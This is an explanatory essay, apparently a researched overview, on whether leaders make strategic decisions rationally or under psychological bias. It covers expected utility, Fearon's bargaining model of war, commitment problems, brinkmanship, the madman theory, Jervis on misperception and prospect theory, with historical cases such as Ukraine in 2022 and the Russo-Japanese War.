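# Do leaders make strategic decisions rationally, or do psychological biases shape them?

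## What does it mean to call a leader's decision rational?

Strategic decisions are choices that commit a state to a course with large and lasting consequences, such as going to war, joining an alliance, building a new weapon or giving up a claim. Scholars in the rationalist tradition, which grew out of economics, treat a decision for war as a choice under uncertainty by people who know what they want and weigh what each option may bring. Political psychologists, who study how leaders think, find overconfidence, anger and stubborn beliefs in the same decisions. The two groups often disagree about facts, but some of their disputes arise only because they mean different things by "rational".

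The debate over Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 involves both kinds of disagreement. Just before the invasion, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, suggested that Vladimir Putin might be "an irrational actor", and the US senator Mitt Romney later called the decision illogical and self-defeating. The American political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato consider it rational in their book *How States Think* (2023). In an extract published by UnHerd, they argue that Putin and his advisers saw a Ukraine allied with the West as a threat to Russia's existence, consulted one another, and chose war after diplomacy had failed. American officials, too, expected Russian troops to reach Kyiv within days. Gluck (2023) objected in *What Makes a State Rational?* that this account leaves out Putin's stated hostility to Ukrainian national identity and the evidence that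 subordinates kept bad news from him.

### Expected utility

Most definitions start from instrumental rationality, which means choosing the option that best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. In expected utility theory, this is the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the leader values an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

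Suppose a leader disputes a province with a neighbour, who offers a settlement that the leader values at 40. Victory in a war would be worth 100, after subtracting the costs of fighting, and defeat would be worth −50. If the leader puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent, war has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55, which is higher than the value of the settlement. If the leader puts it at 50 per cent, war's expected utility is 25, and the leader should settle. The two options are equal at 60 per cent.

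Suppose a leader believes the chance of winning a war is 70 per cent, when the evidence supports only 50. The leader correctly calculates that war is worthwhile at 70 per cent, but it is a mistake at 50. People who take "given what one believes" literally will call this leader rational, while those who also require beliefs to fit the available evidence will not. Much of the argument over bias is about how leaders form their beliefs, before they weigh any options.

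### When the other side chooses too

The result of a strategic choice also depends on what an opponent does. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, defines a best reply as the option that serves one side best against a given choice by the other. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals must each decide whether to build a new missile. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by building, whether the rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). Both therefore build and get 1, when they could each have had 3. This bad result comes from the situation, not from bad reasoning by either government. *Critiques of the Rational Actor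 Model and Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Alden, 2017) describes how the strategist Thomas Schelling built on the prisoner's dilemma to study the nuclear arms race. In many other games, the best choice depends on what the rival does, so a leader must form a view of the rival's goals and beliefs to predict it.

### Outcome, process, consistency and morality

Romney judged Putin's decision to invade Ukraine by its outcome. A commentator in The Hill did the same at greater length, citing close to a million Russian dead and wounded, a ruined economy, and Finland and Sweden in NATO. These results help show whether the war was good for Russia, but they reflect on the quality of the decision only to the extent that Putin could have foreseen them.

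A rational decision can still turn out badly. If a hundred leaders each went to war with a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each had judged those odds correctly, about thirty would lose, even though their decisions were as good as those of the leaders who won.

Defeat is some evidence that a leader misjudged the odds. Suppose a leader put the chance of victory at 70 per cent, and an observer thought beforehand that the true chance was equally likely to be 70 or 40 per cent. Defeat has a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so after a defeat the observer should think the leader's estimate twice as likely to have been wrong as right. That is grounds for suspicion, but to judge whether the decision was rational, a historian has to look at what the leader knew and how the leader used it. The same applies to victories, since a reckless leader can be lucky.

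*Political Leadership and Decision Analysis* (Brulé, Mintz and DeRouen, 2013) lists two requirements for consistent preferences. Preferences must be transitive, so a leader who prefers diplomacy to sanctions, and sanctions to force, must prefer diplomacy to force. They must also be invariant, meaning that they don't change when the same information is worded differently. A leader who would fight on hearing of a 70 per cent chance of success, but not on hearing of a 30 per cent chance of failure, violates invariance. These requirements apply only to preferences, so a leader can meet both and still hold absurd beliefs about the enemy.

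Instrumental rationality concerns the fit between means and ends, so a government can be rational in carefully planning a murderous conquest. Gluck explains that Mearsheimer and Rosato do set one condition on ends: a state must put its own survival first. Some critics still call a war irrational on moral grounds, because it is criminal. The Russia specialist Nina Khrushcheva, whom Mearsheimer and Rosato quote, placed Putin in "a long line of irrational tyrants" for an unprovoked attack.

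### Three standards

Expected utility is the most exacting standard in common use. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* quotes Mearsheimer and Rosato conceding that scholars widely regard it as the "canonical definition" of strategic rationality. By this standard, leaders are irrational if they choose an option with lower expected utility than another available option, if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if their choice changes when the same options are worded differently. On the stricter reading, leaders are also irrational if they misjudge probabilities that the evidence makes plain.

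Mearsheimer and Rosato reject the formula for world politics. The American Conservative quotes them as arguing that it requires objective probabilities, while information about other states is "scarce and unreliable". Gluck replies that some events are clearly more likely than others. For example, the United States is right to prepare for a terrorist attack before it prepares for a British landing in Massachusetts. His reply is strong because leaders seldom need an exact figure. In the earlier example, the leader only needs to know whether the chance of victory is above or below 60 per cent. When nobody can know even that, the formula is little help.

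Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, started from the limits of the human mind. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* summarises his reasoning that information about alternatives is hard to gather and many consequences are unknowable. People therefore have what he called bounded rationality, and they "satisfice", which means they search only until they find an option that is good enough. Suppose the leader with the disputed province will accept any option worth 30 or more. The leader first considers sanctions, worth 20, and rejects them. The leader then considers the settlement, worth 40, and accepts it without ever working out that war has an expected utility of 55. If an adviser had raised war first, the leader would have chosen it, so the order in which options are raised can decide between war and peace.

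A maximiser would fault a leader for settling for a good enough option, but Simon would not. By his standard, a leader can still fail in narrower ways, such as by accepting an option below their own threshold or keeping to a way of searching that plainly does not suit the problem. But if analysts are free to guess the threshold, they can make almost any choice look reasonable. Simon saw a similar weakness in both bounded and fully maximising models of rationality. His *Human Nature in Politics* (1985) concluded that their predictions about politics rest mainly on added assumptions, for instance about what people want. Knowing that a leader is rational therefore tells us little unless we also know the leader's goals and beliefs.

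The third standard is Mearsheimer and Rosato's own. They call leaders rational if they work from a credible theory, meaning a logically sound and evidence-backed account of how a policy will produce its result. For a state to be rational, its policymakers must also choose the policy through real deliberation, which Mearsheimer and Rosato describe as "robust and uninhibited" debate. A policy is non-rational if it rests on a discredited theory, such as the domino theory that a change of regime in one country topples neighbouring regimes in turn. Reasoning by analogy or by rule of thumb is also non-rational, as John West notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. The same is true of a process in which officials silence, coerce or lie to one another. Mearsheimer and Rosato conclude that, by this definition, most states are rational most of the time.

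Both halves of the standard are hard to apply. Their list of non-credible theories includes several that scholars still defend. One of these, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality*, is the theory of audience costs, which holds that leaders make threats believable by risking punishment at home for backing down. A leader who acted on it would fail their test, even though many political scientists consider the theory credible. Gluck points out that a group can meet their deliberation requirement even if its members agree from the start and so never debate.

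Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo (2023), in *Thinking Like a State*, disagreed over how to tell genuine debate from staged debate. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political psychologist, recalled the televised meeting of Russia's Security Council three days before the invasion, at which every member agreed with Putin. She wrote that if that process counts as rational, it is unclear what would not. Historians face a similar difficulty with expected utility, since they cannot observe the probabilities a leader assigned. But they can at least learn from minutes and memoirs whether anyone objected, and a standard that counts a decision as rational even when everyone agreed from the outset makes poor use of that evidence.

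### Bias, emotion and personality

A bias is an error of judgement that goes in the same direction across many decisions. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, because a leader who overrates the army in some cases and underrates it in others will err both towards war and away from it. But a leader who always overestimates the chance of victory by ten percentage points will err only towards war.

Emotion is a felt reaction, such as fear, anger or pride, that directs attention and prompts action. Personality means the lasting traits that distinguish one leader from another. Brulé and colleagues cite research on nationalism, dogmatism, belief in one's control over events, and complexity of thinking. Neither emotion nor personality has to involve an error. A leader who craves glory might value victory at 150, while another values it at 100. The first should fight if the chance of winning is above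 45 per cent and the second only if it is above 60, and both would be maximising expected utility. An observer who sees only the decision for war cannot tell whether it came from an unusual goal or a biased estimate.

Mercer (2005), in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, rejects the assumption, long held by scholars on both sides, that psychology matters only when reasoning goes wrong. Rationalists use incentives to explain behaviour without examining anyone's mind, but he argues that an incentive's effect depends on what a person wants and believes. Among students who barely pass an exam, for example, some work harder, some blame the exam and some celebrate. The effect of a threat against a foreign government also depends on what its leaders want and believe, so a model of deterrence already contains psychological assumptions, whether or not its author admits them.

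Mercer then questions the standard used to judge whether a decision is rational. Psychologists can measure how far people stray from probability theory when they reason about a fair coin, because the theory gives one right answer, but few problems in foreign policy have such an answer. The rational model may also mislead leaders. Rationalists have advised them to defend a reputation for resolve, while Mercer's own earlier research suggests that such reputations seldom form. If he is right, a leader who fights for reputation makes a mistake by following the supposedly rational advice.

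Mercer's last argument is that good judgement needs emotion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied a patient known as "Elliot", who lost the ability to feel after surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot kept his memory, language and intelligence, but made one ruinous decision after another. Another patient spent nearly half an hour comparing two dates for an appointment, until someone chose for him. Mercer extends the argument to trust. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, many people cooperate, and they commonly end up better off than those who defect.

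The clinical cases show only that choice breaks down when feeling is absent. They don't settle whether a furious leader judges better than a calm one, and Mercer accepts that emotion can also mislead. Trust, too, helps only when it is mutual. In the missile game, two trusting governments get 3 each, but a trusting government that faces a calculating one gets 0. Still, emotion in a decision is not enough to show that the decision was irrational, because emotion and rationality can occur together. In a review of *How States Think* (2024), Geoffrey Roberts agrees that Soviet leaders weighed the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia collectively, but he faults the book for missing the role that emotion played.

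The two camps may also disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that when psychologists change particular assumptions in a model, Mearsheimer and Rosato mistake this for a rejection of rationality itself.

### Rational leaders and rational states

A cabinet can have inconsistent preferences even when each minister's preferences are consistent, which complicates the rationalist approach of treating a state as a single actor with one set of goals, as rationalists often do. Suppose one minister ranks diplomacy first, then sanctions, then force. Another ranks sanctions first, then force, then diplomacy, and a third ranks force first, then diplomacy, then sanctions. If they vote on the options in pairs, diplomacy beats sanctions, sanctions beat force, and force beats diplomacy, each by two to one. The cabinet's preferences are circular,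 so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always avoid such problems.

In Mearsheimer and Rosato's account, deliberation turns many views into one policy, and a final decision-maker settles any disagreements that remain. Yarhi-Milo replies that they never show how debate removes participants' biases. Discussion can strengthen beliefs that members already share, or produce groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. It can also work as its defenders hope when advisers hold different views, have equal access to resources and have enough time.

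Evidence about a leader's reasoning thus does not settle whether the state's decision process was sound, or vice versa, because a leader who reasons well can preside over a broken process and a sound process can restrain one who reasons poorly. Putin's speech on the day of the invasion, with its argument about NATO's eastward expansion, is evidence of how he reasoned, or of how he wished to appear to reason. Whether any official in Moscow could have told him that the war would go badly depends on how the Russian state worked, which the speech does not show.

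## How can rational leaders end up in a war that costs both sides?

In the earlier example of a disputed province, war was worth 55 to the leader and the neighbour's offer only 40, so the leader should fight. But the neighbour would also lose soldiers and money in a war, and might do better by raising the offer to 56. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon made the failure to reach such a deal the central puzzle about war. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to them beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. Anyone who claims that two rational governments fought therefore has to explain why they could not agree.

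### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also lowers A's payoff by a and B's by b, whoever wins. War is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, so A's share must be below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. Political scientists call this set of splits the bargaining range.

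If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, then war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Both gain from any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory. The width of this range, 0.25, equals the combined cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. A's strength affects only where the range lies. If A's chance rose to 80 per cent, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95. B would have to give up more, but both would still do better without a war.

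Fearon makes three assumptions. Both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Neither likes gambling, so each would prefer a certain half of the territory to an even chance of all or nothing. (Fearon thought Hitler might be an exception.) The sides can also divide the territory in any proportion. Under these assumptions, some familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Many scholars say wars happen because no world government can prevent them. Fearon answers that this explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off.

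### Private information and bluffing

The two sides may not know where the bargaining range lies. A government has private information when it knows something about its own strength or resolve that its opponent does not. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B would lose 0.15 by fighting, and a 20 per cent chance that B is tougher and would lose only 0.05. A can demand 0.65 of the territory, which even a tough B would just accept, or 0.75, which only a weak B would accept. Demanding 0.65 gives A that share for certain, while demanding 0.75 gives it an 80 per cent chance of 0.75 and a 20 per cent chance of a war worth 0.5, an average of 0.7. If A is rational, it demands 0.75 and runs a one-in-five risk of war.

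Fearon then explains why B can't simply tell A how tough it is. A weak B would keep an extra 0.1 of the territory if A believed it was tough, so weak and tough governments will make the same claim, and A will learn nothing from it. To be believed, a government has to do something that a less resolved government would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army or sending troops to defend an ally. Many of these steps make war more likely, so a rational leader may have to risk war to show that they are willing to fight.

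In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had reason to issue the warning whether or not it meant to fight, so the Germans learned little from it.

Fearon's other case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 percent, which political scientists call mutual optimism. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned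 to win without spoiling the plan.

This explains Japan's silence better than Russia's confidence. Fearon himself notes that rational leaders should distrust their own estimate when they know the opponent has secrets. He also cites the historian Ian Nish, who found that many Russians held a "derisory" view of the Japanese military. Nish suggested that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this contempt, but a psychologist could just as easily call it overconfidence.

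### When a promise cannot bind

Rational states can also fight when neither has any secrets. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later have a reason to break it. The main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger.

Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war with B over a territory today, but will have only a 30 per cent chance from next year. By fighting, each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory's value over all the years to come. War now is therefore worth 70 per cent of that value to A and 10 per cent to B, so both would gain if B let A keep 75 per cent of the territory for good. But next year B will have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war will be worth 60 per cent to it. B will then no longer accept 25 per cent, and no court can make it keep its promise.

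Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out when such promises fall short. Let q be A's later chance of winning and d the weight that A places on the future. Here d is 0.9, so this year counts for a tenth of the total. The most that B can give A this year is the whole territory, which contributes 1 − d. In later years, B will concede at most q + b before it prefers to fight. A therefore attacks now if

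p − a > (1 − d) + d(q + b).

The left side is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The right side is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.46. War is better for A than the best peace B can credibly offer, even though both sides know the odds exactly. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, the right side would be 0.73, and B could offer A enough to prevent the war.

Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. A rising state can therefore have a reason to give up some of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" between great powers. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918, including the First World War, started as a preventive war.

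### Powell's generalisation

Fearon listed a third possible cause of war, a prize that the sides cannot divide, but thought it less important. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. But governments can usually compensate the side that gives up the prize with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Rivals can also allocate prizes by lottery, as Fearon notes Mafia families did with construction contracts.

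Powell built on the idea of awarding an indivisible prize by lottery. If A had a 0.6 probability of winning the prize in a war, the two states could draw lots with the same odds. Avoiding the costs of war in the first example would raise A's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's from 0.25 to 0.4. But the loser of the draw could still go to war. An indivisible prize therefore causes war only when the states cannot commit to a peaceful way of awarding it, so Powell classes indivisibility as a commitment problem.

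He also found a common mechanism behind preventive war and two other situations that Fearon had described. One is a large advantage to striking first. Suppose that in the first example A would win with a probability of 0.75 if it attacked and 0.45 if B did. A would then attack unless it got at least 0.65 of the territory, and B would attack unless it kept at least 0.4. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so no split would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubted that this often happens in such a pure form, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The other situation is a dispute over land that itself confers military power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such land will be less able to resist the next demand.

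In all three cases, a state that keeps the peace lets its opponent become much stronger in a short time. Powell showed that war follows if this gain exceeds what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the preventive-war example, the share that B can secure by force rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Multiplying the later figure by d gives 0.54, so the gain is 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44, while peace would save only 0.2. If B grew by the same amount in ten equal yearly steps, no single step would exceed the saving. Powell (2004) had earlier traced coups and secessionist civil wars to the same problem.

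Powell's article also covers two causes that have less to do with a rival's growth. The first is domestic politics. A war might help a ruling faction stay in power, and the opposition might be unable to promise credibly to look after the faction once it loses office. The faction's leader may then rationally choose war, even though it is bad for the state, because the faction would rather have a large share of a damaged country than a small share of an undamaged one.

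The other is the cost of deterrence. A state may prefer to fight if the arms needed to deter an enemy year after year cost more than a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

### Threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear war would harm both sides far more than any prize could benefit them. The bargaining range is therefore very wide, but a threat to start such a war on purpose is hard to believe. Thomas Schelling offered a solution in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A leader can take a step that might lead to war without anyone deciding to start one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the core of brinkmanship.

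History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two quarrelling climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, and wait for the other to back down.

Suppose two governments would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and winning their dispute is worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second. The first would rather lose 10 than 1,000, so nobody will believe that it would attack deliberately. But it can send warships into contested waters and create a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental war, which gives each side an expected loss of 5. That risk is worth running for a prize of 10 but not for a prize of 4, so the second government should give way. Both have acted rationally, yet if ten confrontations each ran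 this risk to the end, the total chance of war would be about 5 per cent. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis along these lines, and their results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink of war.

The strategy works only if leaders can lose control of events. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, notes how much American strategic thought rests on the belief that they can, which the historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned. If he is right that great wars come from deliberate decisions, a leader near the brink runs a smaller risk than Schelling supposed, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to yield.

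### Does it pay to seem mad?

A leader can also raise the apparent risk by seeming irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist in Schelling's circle, gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", according to History News Network. The idea later became known as the madman theory. Fortune (2026) traces its roots to Machiavelli and reports that Richard Nixon used the term to explain how he hoped to force North Vietnam to surrender.

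In the nuclear example, suppose the second government believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its opponent is unbalanced enough to start a war if refused. Refusing then carries an expected loss of 10, more than the 4 at stake, so the second government should give in. A sane leader could therefore benefit from a reputation for being unbalanced.

But giving in helps only if it makes war less likely. If the second government thinks the same leader might attack even after a concession, with a probability of 0.8 per cent, conceding lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth 2, less than the 4 it would give up, so it should refuse. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk on the subject, describes this trade-off, in which a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong.

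The political scientist Roseanne McManus ran the first large-scale test of the madman theory in *Crazy like a Fox?* She used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, then compared how they fared. Improbable Research's *The Madman Theory* (2020) reports that such a reputation harmed general deterrence, a leader's ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, depending on the conditions. McManus traced the harm to a commitment problem.

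Her data cannot fully separate the effect of a reputation from its causes, because journalists may be more willing to call a leader mad when that leader is already in trouble abroad. In a 2017 LSE article on her early results, she also warned that a leader who really is mad will probably make strategic errors. Case studies give the strategy little more support. North Vietnam did not surrender to Nixon. Two researchers whose work appears at the MIT Center for International Studies reviewed the logic and evidence in 2020 and found three recurring problems that they thought should make any leader hesitate. Feigned madness may help in particular crises, but on this evidence a rational leader would seldom choose it as a general policy.

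### Could such explanations fit any war?

After almost any war, a historian can find a secret one side kept or a shift in power one side feared. If that is enough to call the war rational, almost no war could be evidence against the rationalist theory. Powell warned of this danger, writing that "commitment problem" would become a "catch-all label" if the mechanism behind it differed in every case.

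*War Is in the Error Term* makes the related objection that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient. Governments keep secrets in many disputes that end peacefully. In the example of the bold demand, war follows one time in five, and A cannot tell beforehand which time it will be. If it could, it would have lowered its demand. Whether a particular dispute ends in war is then a matter of chance, which Fearon's conditions cannot explain.

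Defenders can reply that the theory still predicts patterns across many wars. If private information is the cause, wars should start when the sides know little about each other and end once the fighting has revealed their strength. If a commitment problem is the cause, wars should start before a large and rapid shift in power, and they may continue long after both sides know the odds.

The length of wars gives some support to this distinction. In data Powell cites, 78 wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. By contrast, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon has observed that after a few years, both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve, so secrecy cannot explain why they keep fighting. A commitment problem can explain it, since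 rebels who disarm can no longer enforce any deal.

Powell also uses the lead-up to the Second World War to tell the two causes apart. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, Britain should have moved closer to a settlement as it learned what Hitler wanted. Instead, it became more willing to fight. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concedes that Hitler's doubts about British resolve probably affected the timing of the war, but he argues that the two countries would have fought eventually even without those doubts.

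Some of the theory's predictions fail. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows, yet Germany and Japan were both rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that no existing version of the commitment problem explained how peace returns, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey required of any theory of war. These failures show that the theory can conflict with the evidence, but they do not show whether its successes come from rational leaders. Most wars between states are short, as one would expect if secrecy caused them, but mistaken optimism would also produce short wars, because battles would teach an overconfident government its real strength.

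## Which biases are leaders said to have, and how does each change a decision?

The American political scientist Robert Jervis studied how leaders use evidence about a rival, such as intelligence reports and diplomats' warnings, most fully in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *Cognitive and affective constraints on the decisionmaker* (DeLeon, 1977) highlights the book's claim that leaders rarely recognise their own preconceptions, let alone how these affect their decisions.

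### Fitting new evidence to old beliefs

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that leaders tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are sure of their theory. He drew on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which were the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones, and once something had partly confirmed their guess, almost nothing would change it.

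Jervis thinks leaders are more often too closed to new evidence than too open, though holding on to a belief can be sensible. Scientists would make no progress if they dropped a good theory at every odd measurement, but keeping the theory sometimes makes them miss a discovery. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a star had apparently moved, crossed out the observation, and so failed to discover Neptune. Jervis warns against condemning him too quickly.

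Suppose a leader is 90 per cent sure that a rival is hostile. The rival then makes a conciliatory gesture that a peaceful state would be twice as likely to make as a hostile one. By the rules of probability, the leader's confidence should fall to about 82 per cent, and after four independent gestures of this kind, to about 36 per cent. A leader who explains away each gesture separately will still be 90 per cent sure. Jervis expects this when contrary evidence arrives bit by bit, because each piece is small enough to dismiss.

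This bias can favour either war or peace, depending on what the leader already believes. In the 1930s, Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move to his existing view of Hitler instead of studying it with an open mind. Neville Chamberlain did the same, and Jervis finds no basic difference between their methods. Churchill was right about Hitler, but this doesn't show he handled evidence better.

Jervis also doubts that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose. The United States misjudged the political climate in Cuba when it backed the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961. Officials may have believed what they wanted to, but Jervis suggests they were applying a theory that Communist governments are unpopular. He thinks expectations usually matter more than hopes when the two clash.

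### Analogies and the image of the enemy

Some of these expectations come from history. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman immediately thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria rather than the many nineteenth-century European wars that did not concern the United States. According to Jervis, an event is more likely to come to mind if it was recent, mattered greatly to the leader's country, or involved the leader personally. Anthony Eden had left the British government in the 1930s over his views, and events proved him right. Jervis thinks this probably made Eden more likely to see Egypt's president, Nasser, as another Hitler.

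Analogies can also encourage conciliation. Many British and French leaders believed that misunderstandings had caused the First World War, which helps explain why they tried to reassure Hitler. Later Western leaders drew the opposite lesson from Hitler's case and applied it to Russia and China. Both groups gave one vivid event too much weight. A leader estimating how likely a rival is to be an aggressor should count Hitler as one case among many.

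Leaders also tend to see other states as more hostile and more united than they really are. They know about the disagreements and confusion within their own government, but they see only what a rival government ends up doing. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. A leader who makes this mistake may retaliate for a threat the rival government never decided to make.

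### Prospect theory

Jervis describes leaders who misjudge the facts, but in prospect theory people can depart from expected utility even when they know the odds exactly. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed the theory as a description of how people actually choose under risk, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they own now. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less to them than the one before.

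A value function turns these ideas into numbers. With commonly used estimates, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

Suppose a leader must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 50 either way. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70.4. A loss of 100 has a value of about −129.5, so an even chance of it has a value of about −64.7. The gamble feels less bad, so the leader takes it. With gains, the preference reverses. A sure gain of 50 has a value of 31.3 and an even chance of gaining 100 has a value of 28.8, so the leader takes the sure gain.

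The curve alone makes people only slightly risk-seeking. In this example, the leader would still gamble if the chance of losing 100 were 54 per cent, but not if it were 55. People also give extra weight to certain outcomes, and Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, think this effect probably matters more. Most people would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than a sure loss of $900, although by the curve alone the two are almost equal. In Russian roulette, most people would pay more to remove the last bullet than to go from four bullets to three, although each step cuts the chance of death by the same amount.

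Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to take risks when a loss is likely but avoid them when it is unlikely, which is one reason people buy insurance. A leader who fears a small chance of a devastating attack may therefore give up a great deal to be safe. Many accounts of prospect theory leave out unlikely losses and say only that leaders take risks when they face losses.

### What counts as a loss?

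Suppose a leader can accept half of a disputed province, worth 50, or fight for the whole province, worth 100, with an even chance of getting all or none of it. If the leader sees the whole province as rightfully the state's own, the settlement is a sure loss of 50 and the war is the gamble from the last example, so the leader fights. If the leader starts from having nothing, the settlement is a sure gain and the leader accepts it. The final outcomes are the same in both cases. A historian therefore can't tell which choice the theory predicts without knowing the reference point, and inferring that point from the choice would make the theory fit whatever the leader did.

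*Prospect Theory in International Relations* calls locating the reference point one of the hardest parts of applying the theory to crises. Tversky and Kahneman themselves noted that no formal theory was available for framing, the step in which people decide what counts as a gain or loss.

Kahneman and Renshon's partial rule is that people get used to gains faster than to losses. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at $7.12 on average, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. Similarly, a state that seizes territory may soon regard it as its own, while the state that lost it still treats the old border as normal. Both then see giving up the land as a loss and will take risks to avoid it. But the rule can't be used to predict how many years a defeated state needs to adjust, so historians still have to find evidence of what its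 leaders considered normal.

Loss aversion also makes even-handed deals look unfair. Suppose two states are discussing arms cuts, and each sees a cut in its rival's arsenal as a gain and a cut in its own as a loss. The value function implies that each would want the other to cut its arsenal by about 25 per cent in return for cutting its own by 10 per cent. They can't both get this, so a deal that would leave both safer may fail.

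These effects vary between people and situations. In three studies reported in *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023), people's feelings about reference points, options and outcomes helped explain why some took more risks than others. *Three Perspectives on Losses* (2021) describes people paying more attention to losses even when their choices show no loss aversion. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that experienced traders show little loss aversion, and that people are not loss averse about goods they hold to trade. A leader may therefore find it easy to give up territory taken as a bargaining chip.

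### Why hawks sound convincing

Kahneman and Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had discovered in recent decades and noticed that almost all of them favoured hawks. They use "hawkish" to mean inclined to suspicion and aggression in a conflict, and reluctant to trust when a settlement is possible. They argue that when a leader listens to a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence justifies.

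One of these biases is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and neglecting their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. They took the essays as sincere even when they knew that the writers had been told which side to argue. When people dislike someone, they explain only that person's bad behaviour this way. They attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its nature and its concessions to a lack of choice, so hawks seem right whether the enemy yields or not.

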